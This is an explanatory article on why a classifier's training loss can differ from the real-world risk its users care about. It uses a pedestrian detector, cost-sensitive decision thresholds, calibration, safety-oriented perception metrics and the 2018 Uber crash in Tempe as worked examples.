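# When a Learning Algorithm's Loss Function Differs from the User's Idea of Risk

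## What a loss function measures and what a user means by risk

A loss function is the formula that scores each prediction a machine-learning model makes during training. The learning algorithm changes the model to lower that score, so a consequence that appears in neither the score nor the training data has no influence on the result. The score is a measurable proxy for what people want from the system, and the two can differ. Someone who rides in a self-driving car, or crosses the road in front of one, has a view of which mistakes matter. Failing to see a pedestrian may kill someone, while braking for a shadow annoys the passengers and perhaps startles the driver behind. An ordinary loss function only compares the predicted label with the correct one and doesn't measure either consequence.

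Some of the confusion arises because statisticians and safety engineers use the word "risk" for different quantities. Statistical risk is the expected value of the loss over the cases the model will meet. The user's risk is the harm a deployment may cause, as weighed by the people responsible for it or affected by it. The same gap appears in junk-mail filters, loan decisions, the reward functions of driving software and the answers of language models. One response is steering, in which a person changes a system's objective, costs or threshold after its designers have set them. A pedestrian detector is a convenient example for the basic ideas because it gives only two answers and its two kinds of error have such different consequences.

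### Training lowers an average

A pedestrian detector receives a camera image and outputs a probability that a pedestrian is in the car's path. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) sets out how such a model learns. For an input X, true label Y, model h and loss L, the statistical risk is R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)], which is the loss averaged over every combination of input and label, weighted by probability. Nobody knows those probabilities for real roads, so the algorithm instead minimises the empirical risk, which is the average of L(h(x_i), y_i) over m labelled examples. If the examples are independent draws from the distribution the model will later face, the empirical risk approaches the statistical risk as m grows.

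For a yes-or-no question, the obvious loss is one for a wrong answer and zero for a right one. Its average is the error rate, which is one minus the accuracy. This loss is hard to use in training because neural networks learn by gradient descent, in which the algorithm calculates how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each of the model's parameters and then adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The error count stays constant until a prediction flips, and then it jumps, so it has no slope for the algorithm to follow. Babii, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment*, point out that directly minimising a weighted count of errors is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows.

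Practitioners minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that falls as predictions improve. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy. If a detector assigns probability p to a pedestrian being present, its loss is −log p when a pedestrian is there and −log(1 − p) when the road is empty. For a real pedestrian, the loss is 0.105 at p = 0.9, 0.693 at p = 0.5 and 4.605 at p = 0.01. Every small improvement in p lowers the loss, so the algorithm always has a direction in which to adjust the detector's parameters.

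With enough data and a flexible enough model, training with cross-entropy also pushes the output towards the true frequency, which will matter for decisions. Suppose a pedestrian is present in a fraction q of the situations that look alike to the detector. The expected loss in those situations is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), and setting its derivative with respect to p to zero shows that the loss is smallest at p = q.

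A model trained on a surrogate for the error count might do well on the surrogate and badly on the errors. Scott (2018), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs*, shows that if the surrogate meets a certain condition, a model's shortfall on it limits the model's shortfall in cost-weighted errors. For convex losses, the condition can be checked from two slopes at the point where the model's score is zero. In the ordinary logistic loss, which is cross-entropy applied to a score whose sign gives the decision, those slopes are equal and opposite, so the condition holds only if both kinds of error carry the same weight. The logistic loss is therefore a sound substitute for a user who minds a false positive (reporting a pedestrian who is absent) exactly as much as a false negative (missing one who is present). A user who minds one more than the other has to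 change the loss or move the cut-off.

Under cross-entropy, a detector that assigns a 0.99 probability of a pedestrian to an empty road incurs a loss of 4.605, the same loss as when it assigns 0.01 and a pedestrian is there. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch observe that standard losses such as cross-entropy and mean squared error weight every example equally. A confident mistake still adds more to the loss than a hesitant one, but the difference depends on how far off the probability was, not on what would have happened on the road.

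Engineers who then judge the finished model by its accuracy repeat the omission. Kapoor, Lee and colleagues (2010), in *Interactive Optimization for Steering Machine Classification*, give the example of junk mail. A junk message in the inbox is typically a smaller nuisance than a real message in the junk folder, yet accuracy counts each as one error. Standard accounts of learning errors do not help much with this problem. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from engineers in aviation, rail and car-making, include the loss function among the choices that bias a learned model. But the errors they go on to describe come from a family of models too narrow to contain the right function, a training set that is only a sample, and an optimiser that stops short of the best solution. A detector could be free of all three errors and still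 serve its users badly, because none of them measures whether the loss function was the right one.

### Exposure and severity

Safety engineers define risk in terms of harm. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. CCAM Taxonomy's *Risk* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, reproduces this definition. The standard defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, according to a comparison of standards for NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. People have to interpret what "unreasonable" means, since no dataset settles it.

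Engineers grade one hazardous event at a time. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, uses the example of headlights that fail on a dark, winding country road. The engineer rates how badly someone could be hurt on a four-step scale from S0 to S3. The engineer also asks how often cars are in that situation (exposure) and whether anybody could still prevent the injury (controllability).

Abrecht and colleagues compare a common shorthand for risk, exposure times severity, with the machine-learning version. Training already accounts for exposure, because situations that are common on the road are also common in the data and so count for more in the average loss. It accounts for severity only if someone adds it, for instance by weighting the loss, or by duplicating grave cases and removing some trivial ones.

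Suppose a plastic bag blows across the road in one situation out of 100, and a child runs out from between parked cars in one out of 100,000. If the detector is equally bad at both, the bags contribute 1,000 times as much to the average loss as the children do. But if hitting the child is 10,000 times as bad as braking for the bag, errors on children carry ten times the risk, measured as exposure times severity. Improving the detector on bags would therefore reduce the training loss far more, even though the user would benefit far more from improving it on children.

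Varshney adds that an unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold, so a slightly jerky ride is not a safety matter. He also says that safety involves uncertainty as well as risk. With risk, we know the probabilities of the outcomes, whereas with what he calls epistemic uncertainty, we don't know them because we lack knowledge that someone could in principle obtain. A related paper, *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), applies the concern about uncertainty only to harmful outcomes. Where costs stay below the threshold, minimising expected cost is enough.

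The problem matters most when a single decision can do serious harm. Varshney contrasts medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing with systems that pick the top story on a web portal or the compression level of a video stream. Systems of the latter kind make enormous numbers of low-stakes decisions, and their operators can test on millions of clicks, so a loss that ignores severity does little damage. A pedestrian detector also makes enormous numbers of decisions, but a few of them can result in serious harm.

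### From a cost matrix to a threshold

The method for putting severity into a decision is older than machine learning. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald recast statistics as a theory of decisions under uncertainty, in which a procedure's risk is its expected loss and the loss reflects the consequences of acting wrongly. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave a compact treatment for classifiers. It begins with a cost matrix, a table giving the cost of each combination of true class and predicted class. For the detector, with a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm and correct decisions costing nothing, the table is:

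| | Pedestrian present | Road empty |
|---|---|---|
| Car brakes | 0 | C_FP = 1 |
| Car drives on | C_FN = 99 | 0 |

C_FP is the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Let p be the probability that a pedestrian is present. If the car brakes, it pays C_FP whenever the road turns out to be empty, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it drives on, it pays C_FN whenever someone is there, so the expected cost is p × C_FN. Braking is cheaper when

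(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability above which the system acts as if a pedestrian were present. With costs of 99 and 1, the threshold is 1 per cent, so the car should brake when the chance of a pedestrian is 2 per cent, even though the road is almost certainly empty. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

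If the two costs are equal, the formula gives a threshold of 0.5, and Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms, which are designed to maximize accuracy, implicitly use this value. It is still a common default. The scikit-learn documentation page *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* states that this widely used software library's classifiers use a threshold of 0.5, and warns that this is most likely not optimal for the task at hand. A developer who never changes the setting is implicitly treating a missed pedestrian and a needless stop as equally bad.

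Correct decisions may also have costs. Braking for a real pedestrian takes time and wears the brakes. Babii and colleagues give the general formula, which replaces each error cost with a net cost, the cost of the wrong decision minus the cost of the right one in the same circumstances. The threshold is then the false positive's net cost divided by the sum of the two net costs. Multiplying every entry in the cost matrix by the same positive number doesn't change the threshold, so the user needs only the ratio of the net costs and doesn't have to price a life in euros.

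Someone still has to supply the ratio. Babii and colleagues stress that the entries typically come from the decision-maker's own valuation or a cost-benefit analysis rather than from the training data. More road footage will therefore improve the estimate of p but won't help determine C_FN.

The table is also easy to fill in incorrectly. Elkan's example is a well-known German dataset on credit risk, published with a matrix that assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults, 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 to the two correct decisions. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same cash flow whoever the applicant was, so the two entries for refusal ought to be equal. The matrix counts the forgone profit as a cost in one cell without counting the earned profit as a gain in another. This error doesn't change the lending threshold, since the bank should lend when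 the probability of repayment exceeds 5/6 under either accounting. But it does distort the totals when the mix of customers changes. Elkan compares a bank with one customer in each of the four cells to a bank that lends to four customers who all repay. The second bank is better off by 8, but the faulty matrix gives a difference of 6. An operator who compared the yearly cost of braking errors in two cities, one with many pedestrians and one with few, could make the same mistake.

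With more than two classes, no single threshold exists. Kapoor and colleagues' rule is to choose the label with the lowest expected cost, which is calculated by multiplying the probability of each possible true class by the cost of giving that class the label, then adding the products. A detector that distinguishes pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and empty road needs a table of 16 costs, and one with ten classes needs 100. Kapoor and colleagues consider the table tedious to fill in by hand, particularly when the cost is something like a user's annoyance.

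### Why the probabilities have to be right

A threshold of 0.01 works as intended only if a pedestrian is present in one of every hundred situations where the model outputs 0.01. A model is calibrated when events to which it assigns probability p happen a fraction p of the time. (Scott's "calibrated" losses are a separate idea.) Perello Nieto notes in *Introduction to Optimal Decision Making* that optimal decisions strictly require the true probabilities. In practice, engineers use estimates. Training with cross-entropy pushes these estimates toward the true probabilities, but doesn't guarantee that they will match when data is limited or the roads differ from those in the training set.

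How much a given error matters depends on the threshold. Suppose that at dusk the detector assigns a probability of 0.005 to situations in which the real frequency of pedestrians is 0.03. With a threshold of 0.5, the error changes nothing, since the car drives on either way. With a threshold of 0.01, the car drives on when it should brake. Over 1,000 such situations it misses 30 pedestrians, for a total harm of 2,970 units, about three times the 970 units that would result from braking every time.

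Small probabilities are also the hardest to check. Among 1,000 situations that each carry a true 1 per cent chance of a pedestrian, a pedestrian will appear in 10 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. Counts of 7 or 13 would therefore be normal, and a test of that size can hardly distinguish a detector that correctly estimates 0.01 from one whose estimate is off by a third.

Some distortions are fairly harmless. Elkan discusses naive Bayes classifiers, which assume that the input features are independent of one another within each class. Their probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1, but they still tend to rank examples correctly. If the ranking is correct, an engineer can find by experiment which output corresponds to a real probability of 0.01 and use that as the threshold instead. This is harder with several classes, where errors in several probabilities interact with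 several costs. O'Brien, Gupta and Gray analysed that interaction and examined how five transformations of the cost matrix change the boundaries between classes.

### Two detectors on the same roads

A made-up test shows why the choice of measure matters. Of 10,000 road situations, 100 contain a pedestrian. Detector A misses 20 of them and raises 30 false alarms. Detector B misses 2 and raises 300 false alarms. As before, a miss has a weight of 99 and a false alarm has a weight of 1. The last two rows of the table describe cars with no detector.

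| | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 20 | 30 | 99.5% | 2,010 |
| Detector B | 2 | 300 | 97.0% | 498 |
| Never brakes | 100 | 0 | 99.0% | 9,900 |
| Always brakes | 0 | 9,900 | 1.0% | 9,900 |

By accuracy A is the best of the four, and a car that never brakes for anyone beats B by two percentage points. By cost B is about four times better than A. (The two cars without detectors tie because pedestrians appear in exactly 1 per cent of situations, which is also the threshold. With no other information, braking and driving on are equally bad bets.)

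The result does not depend on the figure of 99. Moving from A to B avoids 18 misses and adds 270 false alarms, or 15 for each additional pedestrian detected. Anyone who thinks a miss is more than 15 times as bad as a needless stop should choose B, whether they put the ratio at 50 or 5,000. Below 15, A is the better choice: at 10 to 1, A's total loss is 230 and B's is 320. A ratio that low need not be callous, because it depends on how bad a false alarm is as well as how bad a miss is. B raises 398 alarms, 300 of them false. If hard braking on a busy road regularly causes rear-end collisions, a false alarm is more than a minor nuisance and must be assigned a larger loss.

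A and B might be the same network with two different thresholds. Their training loss would then be identical, and the difference between 2,010 and 498 would come entirely from thresholds chosen after training.

### Where the loss and the user's risk part ways

Weighting all errors equally is the simplest way for a loss to differ from the user's idea of risk, and the easiest to fix. Once someone has stated how many times worse one kind of error is than another, they can apply that ratio to the decision, as above, or use weighted training, in which the loss counts some errors more than others.

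Severity also varies from case to case, which is a harder problem. The matrix above assigns a loss of 99 to every miss, whether the car is doing 50 kilometres an hour or rolling through a car park. Varshney traces this problem to the form of the loss function, which takes only the predicted label and the true label as inputs, while the harm an error does to people may also depend on the situation X. If a miss at walking pace has a loss of only 9, the formula gives a threshold of 0.1. If a false alarm on a motorway with a lorry close behind has a loss of 5, and a miss still has a loss of 99, the threshold is about 0.05. Babii and colleagues therefore write the threshold as a function of the case.

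In Elkan's example of card payments, the probability of fraud at which a bank should refuse a payment depends heavily on the payment's size. The bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It earns 2 per cent of a legitimate payment it approves and loses the whole sum if the payment is fraudulent. By the same comparison as for the car, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15 per cent, and a $10,000 payment when it exceeds about 2 per cent.

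Averaging can hide rare disasters even when the loss assigned to every outcome is correct. Five hundred false alarms with a loss of 1 each and a single accident with a loss of 500 give the same mean over 10,000 situations. Few people would regard them as the same, so some methods use the tail of the distribution, meaning the worst outcomes, instead of the mean. Varshney adds that the argument for minimising an average relies on the law of large numbers, but a deployed system handles a finite number of cases, and the harm it does can be well above the expected value. He argues that the maximum error matters more than the average error for a diagnostic model that doctors will use on a handful of patients. The rarest cases may also be missing from the training data, in which case the model's output for them depends on its built-in assumptions rather than on evidence.

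Finally, some outcomes have no entry in the table, such as passengers who tire of needless stops and switch the system off. The entries also depend on who draws up the table. In Varshney's example of a loan application, the applicant wants approval whatever the data indicate about repayment, the lender wants to approve only those likely to repay, and society wants protected groups to be treated fairly. He observes that only the lender's view is consistent with the loss function people typically choose.

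## What pedestrian detection losses leave out

A car needs information about where a pedestrian is and which way they are moving, as well as whether one is present. A working perception system therefore outputs a list of objects, each with a class, a position and a confidence. Its loss function counts more kinds of error than a yes-or-no detector's does, but it still compares the output with a labelled scene, several steps before anything happens on the road.

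### From the image to the brakes

Suppose a woman is standing on the pavement 60 metres ahead of a self-driving car, and a man is stepping into its lane 15 metres ahead. The detector should draw a box around each of them. Tracking software then links the boxes across frames to estimate each person's speed and heading, and a prediction module estimates where both will be over the next few seconds. The planner checks those predictions against the car's path and picks a trajectory, which the controller turns into steering and braking. Any harm depends on how the car steers and brakes, but training applies the detection loss to the detector's output, before any of the later steps.

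If the detector misses both people, a loss that weights every object equally rises by the same amount for each, even though missing the woman doesn't change what the car does and missing the man means it doesn't brake. Some labeling errors don't affect the car either. Abrecht and colleagues describe a network that meets an unfamiliar sign requiring drivers to stop and mistakes it for a different sign that also requires them to stop, so the car still behaves correctly.

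The benchmarks researchers use to compare finished detectors have the same gap. A common one is average precision, which combines how many of the real objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are false. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, point out that missing a distant parked car counts as much as missing a car that is braking hard just in front. A detector that always reports a phantom object directly ahead also gets roughly the same score as one that always reports a phantom 30 metres behind. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes the same criticism, noting that average precision ignores an object's type and speed.

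Position errors have a direction as well as a size, but standard losses measure only the size. Suppose a pedestrian will be half a metre inside the car's lane in two seconds. A prediction that places her a metre too far into the lane has the same squared error as one that places her a metre too far the other way, on the pavement. The car brakes, as it should, after the first prediction but drives on after the second.

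A loss designed for safety can still have this symmetry. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) multiplies the squared error by a penalty factor whenever the error exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 metres and a factor of 4, for example, an error of 0.4 metres would add 0.16 to the loss and an error of 1 metre would add 4. This discourages large errors, but the formula uses the absolute value of the error, so a 1-metre error that hides the pedestrian from the planner adds the same amount as a 1-metre error that makes no difference. The formula also checks the two coordinates separately, so a prediction that is off by 0.4 metres in each does not trigger the penalty factor, even though it is 0.57 metres from the true position.

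### Why a car can't brake at every doubt

A car can miss fewer pedestrians if its decision threshold is lowered until it brakes at the faintest sign of one. But needless stops can do harm too, and on a busy road they may endanger the people behind. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, not counting a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. In 25 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. These figures come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). They don't show how many of the 25 followed a needless stop, so they are only weak evidence about false alarms.

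False alarms can also last for many seconds. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives an example from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, in which tracking software reported a non-existent object about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds. A planner using that output would treat the space as occupied the whole time.

Pedestrian detection losses also leave out the effect of false alarms on drivers' trust. In the earlier made-up test, detector A missed 20 of 100 pedestrians and detector B missed 2. If B's owners tire of its many false alarms and switch it off for a fraction f of their driving, B misses 2 + 98f pedestrians. If A's owners leave theirs on, B misses more pedestrians than A once f exceeds about 18 per cent.

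Designers may also restrict a system's responses because of its false alarms. Before the Tempe crash, for example, Uber's engineers had programmed their car to wait before braking hard.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before the impact. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB used the car's own data to reconstruct how the software classified the woman and where it predicted she would go:

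| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
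| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's movement from its class and its earlier positions, but it discarded the earlier positions whenever the class changed. Each time it reclassified the woman, it therefore treated her as a new object with no history, and usually as a stationary one. If the new class lasted for a moment, the software assumed that she was moving along her lane like other traffic. It could predict a mid-block crossing only for someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

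At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency because avoiding a collision would have required a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g), or a change in deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the car gave her no alert. Uber told investigators it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres.

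After the delay, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that was enough to prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually. In Tempe, the delay ended 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the alert sounded. The operator took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

For most of the final six seconds, the operator was looking down at where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to respond in time to prevent the crash. It named her failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed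 all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were the drug-impaired pedestrian's crossing of the road and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

### What was a trade-off and what wasn't

The one-second delay involved the same kind of trade-off as a decision threshold. Uber accepted later responses to real hazards in exchange for fewer violent responses to false alarms. The limits on braking can be seen as part of the same trade-off. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. If it had immediately braked at 0.71 g, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 18 mph. But because deceleration could rise at only 5 metres per second cubed, the brakes would have needed up to 1.4 seconds to reach 0.71 g, and the impact speed would have been between 30 and 35 mph. Removing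 the delay alone would therefore have achieved fairly little.

The rule for unavoidable collisions is harder to defend. A car that brakes hard only when it can prevent a crash treats an impact at 18 mph as no better than one at 39 mph. The rule ignores severity, as does a loss that only counts errors, but engineers wrote this rule into the braking logic by hand. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in an experimental system, because such a system will make errors. But it found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads.

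Uber's trade-off also relied on the operator. A late response by the software can kill a pedestrian unless the operator is watching the road and brakes in time. The harm from a false negative therefore depended on how well Uber supervised its operators, and Uber supervised them poorly. About five months before the crash, the company had gone from two people per car to one. It had cameras pointing at the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage.

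Other failures were unrelated to how the system weighed one error against another. Discarding an object's history when its class changes is a bad way to predict its path, and no choice of threshold would have corrected that. A person crossing mid-block was also foreseeable. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and the operators' training covered jaywalking.

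The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was also off, because Uber and Volvo considered it incompatible with Uber's system, not because of false alarms. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

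After the crash, Uber changed both the trade-off and the prediction software. It removed the delay, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact, raised the limit on how quickly deceleration could change from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed, and left Volvo's system on. It also made the software keep an object's history and allow for jaywalking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this is little evidence of what would have happened at 45 mph. The improved prediction is probably the more valuable change, since it can prevent misses without making the car brake on weaker evidence.

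Inattentive supervision also occurs outside test cars, in partially automated vehicles that a driver has to monitor constantly. The NTSB had already found driver inattention and overreliance on automation to be among the causes of crashes involving such vehicles in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. The NTSB also cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures when a system rarely fails. A more accurate detector may therefore make each remaining miss more dangerous, because the person supervising it is less likely to notice the miss.

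### Scoring a detector by what the car does

Average precision would count the events in Tempe as a run of wrong labels on a single object. Several research groups have proposed measures that account for an error's possible consequences. *EPSM* (2025) scores a missed object on its criticality (how necessary it is to perceive the object to avoid danger) and on the severity of a possible collision. For pedestrians, it uses a circular critical zone whose diameter is eight times the person's speed, or about 11 metres at a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) bases its collision score on the impact speed and the kind of road user, and also accounts for how long the system takes to perceive an object that has entered the danger area. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment* (2026) provides a dataset with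 criticality labels and a method for predicting criticality.

All of these require someone to choose the formula. Philion and colleagues instead use a planner to determine which errors matter. They first trained a neural network to predict where a car will go, using about 1.2 million recorded trajectories from nuScenes. The network receives a map and the objects detected over the previous two seconds. For each of a series of moments over roughly the next four seconds, it outputs the probability that the car will be at each point on a grid. To score a detector, they run the network once with the true objects to get a distribution P, and once with the detector's objects to get Q. The score, called PKL (planning KL-divergence), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, which is the sum of P log(P/Q) over all grid points, added up over the future moments. A perfect detector scores zero,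 and higher scores are worse.

Suppose for simplicity that the planner has only two options, stopping and driving on. With the man in the lane, it gives stopping a probability of 0.9, and without him 0.1. A detector that misses him scores 0.9 × log(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.9), which is 1.76. If the woman on the pavement raises the probability of stopping only from 0.10 to 0.12, a detector that misses her scores 0.002.

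Philion and colleagues tested this by deleting five vehicles at a time from the recorded scenes. The penalty grew when the missing vehicles were closer or faster, while the benchmark's score, which experts had designed for driving, stayed about the same. When they applied PKL to a leading detector of the time, the error with the worst score was a phantom object right in front of the car, which made the truck ahead seem to be reversing. In the scene with the best score, the detector reported several pedestrians who didn't exist, but they didn't affect the car's plan because it was waiting at a traffic light. Philion and colleagues acknowledge that a robot taxi looking for its passenger would need to avoid such errors.

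They also showed crowd workers pairs of flawed detections of the same scene and asked which was more dangerous. In 730 responses covering 75 scenes, people agreed with PKL rather than the benchmark score 79 per cent of the time. But the researchers had selected scenes on which the two measures disagreed, so the figure doesn't describe driving in general. Some workers' comments suggested that they hadn't understood the task. The survey also measured non-experts' opinions about which error looks dangerous, rather than accidents.

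A limitation more relevant to the user's risk is that PKL measures how far the plan changes, not how much harm the change does. If the example above is reversed, so that the lane is empty and the detector reports a man who isn't there, the probability of stopping rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and the score is again 1.76. Missing a pedestrian and braking for nobody can therefore receive identical scores, and a user who considers one much worse still has to specify how much worse. The score also depends on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that this is true of all planning-based metrics, and that people should compare scores only if they come from the same planner.

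### Adding the risk of an error to the loss

A better metric can help an engineer choose between finished detectors, but it doesn't change what a detector learns. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) put the consequences of errors into training. Let s be the true state of the world, such as the positions and speeds of everyone involved, and ŝ the perception system's estimate, so that the error is ε = ŝ − s. For each combination of s and ε, they calculate how bad the outcomes would be if the system gave an existing controller an estimate with that error now and typical errors from then on. The result is a risk function ρ(s, ε), which can be set to reflect the average outcome or concentrate on the worst ones.

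The training loss is then

L_R(s, ŝ) = L(s, ŝ) + λρ(s, ŝ − s),

where L is the ordinary loss and λ sets the weight of the risk term. Take the pedestrian who will be half a metre inside the lane. Placing her a metre too far in and a metre too far out both give a squared error of 1. If the risk function assigns 0.1 to the first error and 6 to the second, and λ is 0.5, the losses become 1.05 and 4. Training now pushes harder against the error that hides her from the planner. If a child runs out so close to the car that it will hit them whatever the detector reports, the risk term is the same for every estimate and has no effect on training.

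Corso and colleagues illustrate the method with a system that estimates a pendulum's angle from camera images and uses a motor to try to keep it upright. If the pendulum leans by 0.2 radians and the system estimates 0.4, the motor still pushes it the right way. If the system estimates zero, the motor does nothing and the pendulum keeps falling. Both estimates are off by 0.2 radians, so mean squared error penalizes them equally. In runs of up to 500 time steps, with failure defined as leaning more than 45 degrees, a network trained with the ordinary loss lasted 234 steps on average, while one trained on the same 10,000 examples with the risk term lasted 492.

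They also tried changing the training data instead of the loss. For each state, they subtracted the risk of making no error from the risk of the worst possible error, and collected more examples where the difference was large. With 50 training examples, a network trained on evenly spread data lasted 152 steps on average, and one trained on the selected data reached the maximum of 500 in every trial.

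Their more realistic test used a camera system that detects other aircraft so that a plane can climb or descend to avoid them. They simulated 1,000 encounters, all of which would end in a near-collision if the plane did nothing. The risk-sensitive loss by itself improved safety only slightly. The selected training data reduced near-collisions by 33 per cent, and the two methods together reduced them by 37 per cent. The evidence for the risk-sensitive loss is therefore mixed, since it helped a lot on a toy problem but only a little on this harder task, where most of the improvement came from the choice of training examples.

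The highest-priority examples were encounters with just enough time left to escape if the system detected the other aircraft. Encounters that would end in a collision anyway received little weight. Similarly, the most valuable pedestrian detections should be those made while the car can still stop. According to the 2026 paper on *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics*, Lyssenko and colleagues have developed a safety-adapted loss for pedestrian detection, following earlier work that used the time to a possible collision.

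Applying the aircraft results to driving would take some care. The encounters were simulated and the aircraft flew in straight lines. The method also assumes that the perception system doesn't filter its estimates over time, whereas driving systems typically track objects from frame to frame. Corso and colleagues say that their method doesn't guarantee safety and that systems built with it still need separate testing.

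The biggest difference is in how false positives are treated. The risk function in the aircraft test covers only misses, on the assumption that a false positive makes the system less efficient but has no effect on the risk of a collision. That may be reasonable in open sky, but a car that brakes hard for a pedestrian who isn't there can be hit by a lorry following close behind, so a risk function for cars would have to include false positives too.

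## Putting error costs into training or into the decision

Once someone has decided that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, an engineer can use that figure during training or afterwards. In weighted training, the loss counts errors on pedestrians 99 times as heavily as errors on empty roads, so the figure affects what the detector learns. In ex post adjustment, the engineer trains the detector with an ordinary loss and applies the figure when turning its probabilities into decisions. The simplest case is the 1 per cent threshold from the earlier example. With ideal learning, both methods lead to the same decisions, but real networks learn imperfectly, so the choice of method can affect how well they perform.

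### Why the two methods should agree

Class-weighted cross-entropy multiplies the ordinary loss by a weight w_y that depends on the true class y:

loss = −w_y log p_y,

where p_y is the probability the model gave to the true class. The ordinary loss is lowest when the detector outputs q, the true frequency of pedestrians in situations that look alike to it. With weights of 99 and 1, the expected loss is −99q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 99q / (99q + 1 − q). For any number of classes, the best output for class y is

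w_y q_y / Σ_k w_k q_k.

Weighted training therefore exaggerates probabilities by design. If the true frequency of pedestrians is 2 per cent, the ideal weighted detector outputs 1.98 / (1.98 + 0.98), or 0.67. That is above its threshold of 0.5, so the car brakes. An ordinary detector outputs 0.02, which is above its threshold of 0.01, so the car also brakes. If the true frequency is 0.5 per cent, the outputs are 0.33 and 0.005, and the car drives on in both cases. With either detector, the decision switches at a true frequency of 1 per cent, where the weighted output is exactly 0.5 and the ordinary output is 0.01.

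An engineer who adjusts for error costs after training can either lower the threshold or apply the formula to the ordinary outputs and keep the threshold at 0.5. It would be a mistake to combine weighted training with the 1 per cent threshold, because that would apply the error costs twice. The car would brake whenever the chance of a pedestrian exceeded about 1 in 9,800, as if a miss were 9,801 times as bad as a false alarm. To recover ordinary probabilities from a weighted detector, the engineer divides each output by its class's weight and rescales the results so that they add up to one, which turns 0.67 back into 0.02.

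Resampling has the same aim as weighting but changes the data instead of the loss. The engineer can show the network each pedestrian image 99 times, or keep only one in every 99 empty-road images. In the earlier test of 10,000 situations, the second option would leave 100 empty-road images, as many as there are pedestrian images. Copying images slows training, and discarding them wastes data.

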